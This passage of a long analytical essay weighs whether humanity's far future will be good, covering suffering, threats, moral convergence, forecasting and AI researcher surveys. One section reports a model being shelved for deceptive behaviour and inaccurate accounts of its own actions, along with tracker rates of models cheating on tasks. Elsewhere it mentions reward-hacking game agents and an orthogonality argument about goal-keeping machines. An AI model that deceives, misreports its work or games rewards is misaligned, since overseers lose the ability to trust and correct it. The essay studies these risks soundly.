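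Anyone who can't accept this might decide that no amount of happiness outweighs the worst suffering. On that view, a future across billions of galaxies would almost certainly be bad, because somebody in it would suffer terribly. But the view also implies that a mediocre world is better than a near-perfect one that carries any risk, however small, of a single life in agony. Each position has at least one implication that most people find very hard to believe, so nobody should be sure of either.

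Another objection applies even if suffering gets no special weight. A good life may need many things, such as pleasure, understanding, freedom and love, while intense pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests comparing a world of mindless pleasure with a world of intense physical pain. The first seems mildly good and the second dreadful. If he is right, a civilisation that doesn't try very hard to create good lives could produce plenty that is bad and little that is good. In the example of the happy minds and the workers, minds built only for pleasure might then be worth far less than 1,000 units each.

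The spread of wild animal suffering is a further risk. Humans might one day use biotechnology to relieve suffering in nature, which would be a strong reason to want humanity to survive. But they might also take ecosystems to other planets or simulate them. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they create a million Earth-sized wildernesses would add, in expectation, as much suffering as there is in all of nature on Earth.

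Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply to pessimists that if humanity dies out, aliens or a later species on Earth might settle the same region and behave worse. This would make humanity's future better than the alternative, but not necessarily good. For someone who expects humanity's future to be bad, it is a good reason to prevent extinction only if the others' future would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours, where p is the probability that they settle in our place. If that probability is 10%, their future would have to be more than ten times as bad.

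### Pain and pleasure per unit of energy

If minds built for extreme happiness or suffering are possible, they could matter more than everyone else put together. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, calls matter organised to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy *hedonium*, and matter organised to produce as much pain as possible *dolorium*. For someone who cares only about pleasure and pain, the value of a settled galaxy is then roughly

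energy spent on hedonium × H − energy spent on dolorium × D

where H is the pleasure and D the pain that a joule can produce.

Shulman expects H and D to be equal unless someone finds a reason why they should differ. Human experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. According to Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, most people wouldn't accept torture in exchange for their best experience if both lasted equally long. Shulman's explanation is that a deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one act of mating gains it much less, so natural selection made the pain of injury more intense. A designer of artificial minds would not need to copy this imbalance.

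One reader objected that a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, and that stimulating a nerve easily causes pain, while pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman replied that this too reflects what was useful to evolved animals. That is a good reply about existing brains, but it only removes a reason to think that D is larger and doesn't measure either quantity.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison has a clear meaning. He asks whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride, which nobody can answer because nobody has defined a unit of either. He thinks pleasure and pain face the same difficulty. He adds that even if pleasure and pain took the same energy to produce, machines for producing pain might be easier to build. Shriver, in *The asymmetrical contributions of pleasure and pain to animal welfare*, argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are different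 types of experience rather than opposite ends of one scale. If so, subtracting one from the other may involve a moral judgement about how to trade them off, which studies of energy use could not settle.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that pleasure has an upper limit. On some views that go back to Epicurus, the best state a mind can reach is the complete absence of pain. Hedonium (matter optimized for pleasure) would then be worth little more than contentment, while dolorium (matter optimized for suffering) could still be horrific.

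If H and D are equal, the future is good for a hedonist as long as more energy goes to bliss than to agony, and Shulman thinks that even weak benevolence could be enough. If D is ten times H, more than ten times as much energy must go to bliss as to agony. That ratio seems achievable, because most people would rather create happiness than misery, but threats could lower it. As another of Shulman's readers pointed out, if a group wants to fill space with happy minds, its rivals can demand resources and threaten to create suffering if they don't get them. Anthis notes that groups could commit in advance to ignore such threats, and that rivals need not carry out a threat that works.

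### What scale does to harm

Growth by itself can't turn a bad civilisation into a good one. If each settled star has 10 units of happiness and 9 of suffering, a million stars have a surplus of a million units. If the numbers are reversed, the stars have a deficit of a million. In both cases, total suffering is a million times that of a single star.

The expected value of the future also depends on which civilisations grow most. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a kind civilisation that settles 1,000 stars, and a 5% chance of a cruel one that settles a million. If each star is worth +1 in the kind civilisation and −1 in the cruel one, the expected value is

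0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 1,000,000 = −49,050

If the kind civilisation also settles a million stars, the expected value is +900,000. Kind people might settle fewer, for instance because they want to leave other planets untouched. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report one reason to think they would settle just as many: people who care about the distant future have a motive to gather resources patiently and spend them later. This reason applies only to kind people who also want to expand.

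Even a positive expected value may not justify taking the risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that a reasonable person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. One simple way to do this is to start from the worst outcome and multiply the possible improvement by the square of its probability. Consider a 70% chance of a future worth +1 and a 30% chance of one worth −1. Its ordinary expected value is +0.4, but the cautious calculation gives

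−1 + 0.7² × 2 = −0.02

A person who reasons this way could agree with an optimist about every probability and value and still judge the gamble slightly worse than extinction. If the chance of the good future were 75%, the same person would judge the gamble better than extinction.

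## The aims of people and AI systems

Step 5 of the argument from abundance is that those who direct the wealth aim at good outcomes. How good their aims must be depends on what an optimist forecasts. In the earlier example of minds built for happiness or for work, giving the happy minds a thousandth of all resources made the future better than nothing. A mostly-great future needs far more than that. The people or machines in charge may also not care about either goal.

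### Whether greater intelligence brings better aims

Some optimists hope this problem will solve itself, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and do it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar unspoken assumption, that AI systems become more moral as they perform better.

The best-known argument against this hope is the *orthogonality thesis* from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

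Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally easy to build in. He thinks it would be easier to make a machine that counts grains of sand than one with human values.

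Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that such a man could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that would make a machine powerful.

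A powerful machine would also have a reason to keep its original goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the machine can predict that a future version of itself with a different goal would make fewer.

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths and be motivated to act on them. Häggström set out the conditions for this in 2018: moral truths must exist, intelligent minds must be able to know them, and *moral internalism* must be true. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% internalism. If those opinions were independent, about 27% would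 hold both. The true share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung thinks the argument fails even if all three conditions hold. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists deny only that the professor's moral judgements are sincere, not that such a person could exist. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it was insincere, but everyone would still die.

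In another objection to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters ethically and learning to notice ordinary facts may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, machines that became very intelligent would usually pick up moral abilities on the way. Dung replies that the thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral knowledge, so a superintelligence could be the best moral philosopher in history and still aim only to make paperclips.

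But people do sometimes change their deepest goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that the human equivalents of final goals may be drives that nobody reasons away, such as those for food and air, though hunger strikers who starved to death for a cause are a partial exception. His better answer is that AI systems may get their goals differently. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers choose a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. Systems trained to maximise the score in a video game have found tricks such as moving in circles forever to collect points. Dung leaves open whether engineers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with any reward they chose. If they couldn't, high intelligence would limit the choice of goals.

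The orthogonality thesis implies that if AI successors ran the future, their intelligence would be no evidence that they would use the cosmic endowment well. That would depend on the goals they started with. Successors copied from human brains might inherit human motives, as Bostrom notes, though copying or later upgrades could corrupt those motives.

If the realist reply is right, even a machine that escaped human control might eventually create something wonderful. The outcome might still be a disaster for humans, because the machine could discover the moral truth only after killing everyone, or that truth might not favour keeping humans around. Suppose someone gives the realist reply a 10% chance of being right, and scores an AI-run future at 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. Handing the future to machines with unknown goals then has an expected value of 0.1. That is much better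 than extinction, but it's a poor reason to stop trying to control the machines' goals.

### Evidence from present AI systems

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes an earlier report in which OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

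Other results are more encouraging. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, but Gray Swan gives 8.0% for the newer Gemini 4 Neon. Differences this large suggest that developers have a lot of influence over how their models behave. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that rarely cheats might still exceed its authority.

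All these results are only weak evidence about the distant future. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and running an interstellar civilisation would resemble a test far less than anything models do now. AI systems will also probably design their successors. If each generation had a 1% chance of acquiring bad goals that nobody noticed, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 generations would be about 63%. Better checks might reduce the actual risk per generation, but nobody can measure it yet.

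### Whether people will come to agree

If AI systems do what people want, the future will depend on people's aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, asks whether people will aim for a mostly-great future even if it is a narrow target. Narrow targets aren't always hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

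Future people might work out what is best and set out to achieve it. For this to happen, they would have to come to hold the same moral views after reflection (*moral convergence*), those views would have to be right, and people would have to act on them. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected this. They thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future, because he would eventually see what was valuable and want to bring it about.

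One reason for this hope is that people with very different beliefs already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone thinks health, wealth and freedom are good. Many apparent moral disagreements are about facts, as when two people differ over legalising euthanasia because they predict different consequences.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people agree mainly on means, such as good health, which is useful whatever someone's final goals are. That agreement could end once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, as in the earlier example of a galaxy full of blissful machines.

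People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Present agreement may also reflect how little moral thinking people have done. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that long reflection could drive people apart, especially if they can redesign their own minds. They compare this to people walking in slightly different directions. Two people who set out from the same spot in directions one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres but 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. This comparison assumes, however, that nothing draws their paths together. If reflection is more like climbing a hill, people who start on opposite sides get closer as they go up. Moral realists and their opponents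 disagree, roughly, about whether there is a summit, meaning a moral truth that people's views could converge on.

Optimists can also point to past moral progress. Slavery is illegal, women have gained rights in most countries, and most dictatorships now claim to be democracies. However, people judge the past by present values, so they are likely to see history as moving in the right direction. Prevailing values might also be much more authoritarian today if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

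On some moral views, parts of the record look like decline. If the American birth rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might regard the absence of the hundreds of millions who were never born as an enormous loss.

Like chickens, those missing people can't campaign for themselves the way slaves, workers and women did. In his own Effective Altruism Forum summary of the essay, Will MacAskill adds that developers may train digital minds to endorse their situation, whatever it is like. If people in the future relied on victims to object, they would never notice some of their worst mistakes.

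Superintelligent advisers might notice mistakes that people miss. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the greatest human philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, saying they could barely do philosophy at all. AI could correct people's factual errors and show them what they would believe after a million years of thought.

Facts and logic can't settle every disagreement. In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about everything except morality. Nobody knows how many of today's disagreements are fundamental.

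People may not want the advice either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve particular goals rather than whether those goals are wrong. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that years of ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers instead, and still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that many people would reject the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves as alien. Hearing the arguments might not change their minds, just as it would be hard to persuade a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

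### What moral truth would change

In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is unlikely whether or not moral truths exist. If moral truths exist, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth will probably seem very strange to most of them. If internalism is correct, learning the truth would push people to act against their own interests, so they might avoid learning it, as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If internalism is false, they could learn the truth without changing how they act.

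If there are no moral truths beyond what people would want after reflection, nothing makes everyone converge on the same view. Two utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer can have them. Suppose that the best use of the stars depends on 20 such questions, and that two people have a 90% chance of reaching the same answer to each after reflection. If the answers are independent, the chance that they agree on all 20 is only about 12%.

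This argument holds only if the disagreements would greatly reduce the future's value. If several answers to each question would produce nearly as much value as the best one, people could disagree about most of the questions and still create a mostly-great future.

The argument is also a problem for anyone who assumes that the future will be fine as long as humans stay in charge. Many people expect that humans would agree with one another after reflection, but not with aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either agreement among all these minds or disagreement even among humans. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to exactly the same view, such as a moral truth, would probably influence other minds too. Without such an influence, humans would end up disagreeing with one another as well.

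If they are right, human rulers with slightly wrong values might waste nearly as much of the best feasible future as a paperclip machine would. That is a good reason to care about more than human control, but human control still matters. Most humans hate pain and love somebody, and a paperclip machine does neither. Those feelings could be enough to make a future good, even if not mostly-great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree that someone who expects no convergence should seize as much power as possible because nobody else will pursue the right values. In their example, a person who has a billionth of all power increases it a hundredfold, which adds about a millionth of the value they could achieve with all of it. But many minds may converge, and the future may already be on course for a tenth of its potential. In that case, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds just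 as much value, and they think a person who devotes their life to the problem can raise it by more than that.

### Rich, patient and selfish people

Abundance might improve people's aims directly, because selfish wants run out sooner than generous ones. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

ln c + g/k

where c is what they spend on themselves, g is what they give away and k measures how selfish they are. An extra dollar of their own spending adds 1/c, and an extra dollar of giving adds 1/k. They therefore spend on themselves until c reaches k, then give away everything else. If k is $10 million, someone with $20 million gives away half of it, and someone with $10 billion gives away 99.9%. People with only mild altruism would devote almost all of a galaxy to good causes.

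Billionaires today give away only a small share of what their wealth could earn. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some will give away much more later in life or in their wills. But selfish wants may never run out. Future people could collect galaxies, make endless copies of themselves, or compete to own the largest work of art in the universe. Those who did give everything away might give it to a misguided cause.

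Altruists could also gain influence by being patient, since people who save and invest end up owning more than people who spend. If altruists held 1% of all wealth, and theirs grew by 3% a year while everyone else's grew by 2%, they would own half after about 470 years. But misers and fanatics can be just as patient, and if a small group makes the most important decisions within a few decades, altruists won't have time to build up that share.

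Self-interest can benefit others, so a good future may not require anyone to aim at it. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, and humanity grew rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the world. But markets reward people for serving customers who can pay, and give nobody a reason to create happy lives that don't benefit the creator, or to release digital servants who can't leave.

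### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in *moral trade*, in which people with different values make a deal that each considers an improvement. If people with the right aims could get what they wanted by trading with everyone else, only some people would need to have those aims.

MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists, who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, and total utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the two groups have equal power and split everything equally, including Earth, each gets about half of what it wants. They could instead agree that the environmentalists keep the whole Earth and the utilitarians settle the distant galaxies. The environmentalists would then give up nothing they care about, and the utilitarians would gain about ten billion galaxies in exchange for half a planet.

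The deal could work even if the utilitarians were a tiny minority, as long as the environmentalists didn't care about distant galaxies. Groups could also trade if some want resources soon while others are happy to wait, or if some accept risks that others want to avoid. Superintelligent AI could find such deals easily and write contracts that nobody can break.

Trade helps much less when both sides want as many resources as possible for different purposes. They then gain from trade only if the same resources can serve both purposes. The table gives illustrative values for two groups with equal power, where 1 means a group gets everything it wants.

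| Groups | Value to each without a deal | Value to each with the best deal |
|---|---|---|
| Environmentalists who want Earth, utilitarians who want distant galaxies | 0.5 | about 1 |
| One group wants blissful minds, the other wise minds, and a mind can be 80% as good on both counts | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worshippers of two rival gods, who each want every star to honour their own | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worshippers have more in common with each other than with the environmentalists, but they have less to trade. This is a serious problem if the right moral view is linear, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the value. Its supporters would compete with everyone else who wanted endless resources, and that may increasingly include very rich people who have satisfied their other wants.

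Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, perhaps one in 100 of those with roughly linear wants will be. The altruists would start with 1% of the distant galaxies and have little to gain from trade, so they would end up far short of a mostly-great future even if they all agreed.

An agreement might be easier to reach early, while people are still fairly poor by cosmic standards. Many would then give up any claim to distant galaxies in return for a guaranteed comfortable life, but they may want the galaxies too once they have that life.

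Someone who holds the right view must also have enough power to bargain for it. Suppose one powerful person in 1,000 would reach that view and act on it. If a million people share power, about 1,000 of them can trade on its behalf. If ten people hold all the power, there is only about a 1% chance that any of them will do so. Majority rule isn't a complete solution, because a majority could ban something that matters little to them but that a minority considers supremely valuable.

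### How threats could undo the gains

People who can trade can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Bob would probably have preferred a world without Alice to either outcome.

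Let f be the share of all resources that people use to carry out threats, and D how bad each unit used in this way is, compared with the good that a unit can do. If everyone else uses their resources perfectly, the future is worth

(1 − f) − fD

The table gives the share that would spoil an otherwise perfect future.

| Harm per unit (D) | Share that leaves the future short of mostly-great | Share that makes it worse than extinction |
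|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 25% | over 50% |
| 10 | over 4.5% | over 9.1% |
| 100 | over 0.5% | over 1.0% |

Some moral views are even more sensitive to threats. If goods and bads are counted separately and each has an upper limit, a huge civilisation could reach both limits, and the future would be worth nothing overall. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that preventing threats deserves a lot of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. If threats were prevented, they think trade could produce a mostly-great future on most of the views they consider, though not on linear ones.

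Threats do damage even if nobody carries them out. Decent people are probably less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. People who expect to profit from extortion would have little reason to agree to a law against threats. Public research on threats is scarce, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in depth, which leaves a large gap in the case for trade.

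### MacAskill's changing estimate

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at under 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after coming across some of the arguments in the later essay, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them more closely.

He is more optimistic mainly because some people may reach the right moral views and trade with the rest. His optimism is limited because many groups may want endless resources, threats may be hard to prevent, and a few people could take power or a majority could forbid the best uses of resources.

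Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, multiplies an estimate of this kind by the probability of survival to get the expected value of the future. With an 80% chance of survival and a value of 7.5% if humanity survives, the result is 6%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 7.5%, while doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 12%. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore see more room to improve how well the future goes than to improve humanity's chance of survival.

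A figure of 7% could describe very different forecasts. It could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of one worth almost nothing, or the certainty of a pleasant future that achieves 7% of its potential. It could also mean a 15% chance of the best feasible future, an 8% chance of one as bad as the best is good, and a 77% chance of one worth almost nothing.

Readers who expect even a dictator to discover and pursue what is good would put the figure much higher, while someone who worries more about suffering could put it below zero. MacAskill says he is confident that the value is above 1%, at least when he sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which he calls "a big caveat". A future with such suffering could be ten times as bad as the best feasible future is good. A 1% chance of that would subtract ten percentage points, enough to cancel his whole estimate.

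New arguments have already raised his estimate at least fivefold, without any new data about the future, and arguments about threats or suffering could easily lower it by as much.

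## The reliability of long-run forecasts

The argument from abundance needs all five of its steps to hold, so someone can be fairly confident of each step and still have little reason to be confident of the conclusion. Most of the steps also reach much further into the future than any social forecast anyone has been able to check.

### Combining the five steps

The probability that all five steps hold is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

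P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The vertical bar means "given". If every factor is 90%, the product is 59%. If every factor is 70%, it is only 17%. An optimist who wants to be 90% sure of the whole argument has to be about 98% sure of each step. (The five-factor model in *No Easy Eutopia* multiplied amounts of value, whereas this calculation multiplies probabilities.)

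It is easy to get this calculation wrong by judging each step separately. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people will govern themselves well, in which case steps 3, 4 and 5 each have a 95% chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 69% chance, and three such steps multiply to 33%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure is

0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.3³ ≈ 53%.

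Success at one step can also make another less likely. If Amodei is right that AI is moving too fast for political institutions, then success at step 2 should lower an optimist's confidence in step 4.

If a step fails, people may also fix it later. A society that shares its wealth badly for a century could share it well for the next million years, unless it goes extinct or locks in its bad institutions first.

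The future could also go well in other ways. If nobody ever settles space, as step 2 requires, people might still live good lives on Earth for a very long time. The product is therefore the probability that the argument works, and the probability of a good future is at least that high if the five steps are enough to produce one.

The table shows how much difference this makes. The third column assumes people have a 50% chance of repairing any step that fails. The last column also assumes a 40% chance that the future goes well even if the argument fails.

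| Probability of each step | All five hold | With repairs | With repairs and other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 88% | 93% |
| 90% | 59% | 77% | 86% |
| 70% | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 24% | 54% |

I invented the 50% and the 40%, and together they turn a forecast of 17% into one of 67%.

The estimate also depends on how someone divides up the argument. Five steps at 90% each multiply to 59%. Splitting each step in two and giving each half 90% reduces the total to 35%, although nothing about the world has changed. Pessimistic arguments have the same problem. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the case that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave them probabilities between 40% and 95%, which multiplied to about 5%. He later raised his estimate to over 10%.

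Adding up reasons for and against a good future, as Anthis did, avoids long chains of reasoning but can count the same consideration twice. The decline of violence and people's good intentions are both reasons for hope, but the decline may be part of the evidence for the intentions. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks each reason doubles the odds of a good future. Two independent reasons raise the probability to 80%. If they are one reason described in two ways, the probability should rise only to 67%.

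### The record of past forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years asking 284 experts for probabilities of political and economic events, then checked what happened. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could predict more than the "excruciatingly obvious" ten years out. Extending current trends was about as accurate as asking the experts.

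Tetlock and three colleagues later tested experts on easier questions, about things that rarely change. They used forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders shift within 5, 10 or 25 years. Specialists beat educated generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell over longer periods on both subjects, and faster on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades on some questions, but nobody has shown that it does so for the future of human values.

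Forecasts of technology have a mixed record. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Judges who assessed the list for Richard Albright in 2002 rated fewer than half of the forecasts as both good and timely. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, probably because those industries had followed steady trends for decades. This is mildly encouraging for step 2. Keynes's forecast was similar, in that he was right about the growth of income but wrong about how people would use it.

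Kruus collects further evidence that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Granger and Jeon found that "major breaks" in trends make forecasting even 30 years ahead extremely difficult. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues examined past predictions about AI and judged the long-term ones unreliable. Even population forecasters, who know how many potential parents are already alive, rarely look more than about a century ahead.

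Superforecasters do better than ordinary experts, but their forecasts a year before an event have roughly double the error score of those they make just before it. Kruus infers that their accuracy would probably fall to the level of chance at a horizon of a century or less. This inference extends a one-year result a long way, and accuracy seems to decline at different speeds on different subjects. Nobody has yet measured how accurate superforecasters are over decades.

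### Why the Sun is easier to predict than society

Astronomers expect the Sun to keep burning hydrogen for about 5 billion years. Their forecast covers 100 million times as long as a 50-year economic forecast, yet it is far more reliable. The Sun's future depends mainly on its mass and composition, and astronomers can check their theory against other stars of many ages. The random movements of the Sun's particles average out, and nothing in the Sun reacts to a forecast, whereas a government that hears of a coming famine may import grain and prevent it.

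Physical forecasts also fail when small errors grow. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years:

error after t years = initial error × 10^(t / 10,000,000)

An error of 15 metres in the measurement of Earth's position today becomes an error of 150 metres in a forecast for 10 million years from now. After 100 million years, the error is 150 million kilometres, the distance from Earth to the Sun, so nobody can say which part of its orbit Earth will be in. But Earth will very probably still be circling the Sun at about the same distance. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by predicting quantities, such as this distance, that don't depend on the exact starting conditions.

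Some forecasts about civilisation work in the same way. If nothing can travel faster than light, a civilisation's reach can't grow faster than the cube of time, whatever its politics. Lock-in might also make the distant future easier to predict. If an institution could keep its values for a trillion years, a forecaster would need to know only which institution came to power. This is the best answer to Kruus's evidence on declining accuracy. But the forecaster would still have to predict the outcome of a political struggle that might take decades, and political forecasts over decades have a poor record.

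David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that the Sun's colour billions of years from now depends on what happens to intelligent life on Earth, because our descendants might be able to change it. Anyone who expects AI to put a Dyson sphere around the Sun has to agree that the Sun's future is partly a social question. Physics therefore gives firm forecasts of the resources at step 1 only for as long as nobody uses them.

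### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers show whether people who know the technology share the optimists' confidence, but they can't replace a track record. The research project AI Impacts has run the best-known series since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

One question in the series comes close to asking for an optimistic forecast. Respondents are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* reproduces wording in which respondents then divide 100% between five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

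*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round of the survey, to which 352 researchers responded. The median probabilities they gave were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because each median was taken separately. By 2023 the sample had grown to 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68.3% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These answers don't settle whether the future has a positive expected value, because the survey didn't measure how good or bad each outcome would be.

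In the fourth round, AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents answered in December 2024. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 people who published in leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

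The next table compares answers to the standard wording with answers from an audience at a Harvard talk on AI risk, who were asked a slightly different version before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the source of the Harvard figures, attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who chose to attend.

| Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
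| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | about 50% | 50.5% |

The researchers' median doubled in a year while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. The spread is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

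A low response rate could also distort the figures. In a discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the rest. Correcting for that bias would lower the share giving at least a 10% risk from 40% to about 20%. The same correction would halve the 51% in the latest round, but would still leave about 26% of the field giving a risk that high.

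Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. The two definitions differ somewhat, but a gap of 56 years suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view. Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive to wording, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that four versions of that question produced similar answers.

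*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AI that matches human abilities. I would add that the people surveyed are experts mainly on step 2, because training a language model teaches someone little about how governments will share wealth or whether digital minds will be happy.

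Smaller polls show a similar division. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity while 29.1% expected a bad one, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of catastrophe. Three mathematicians put it between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

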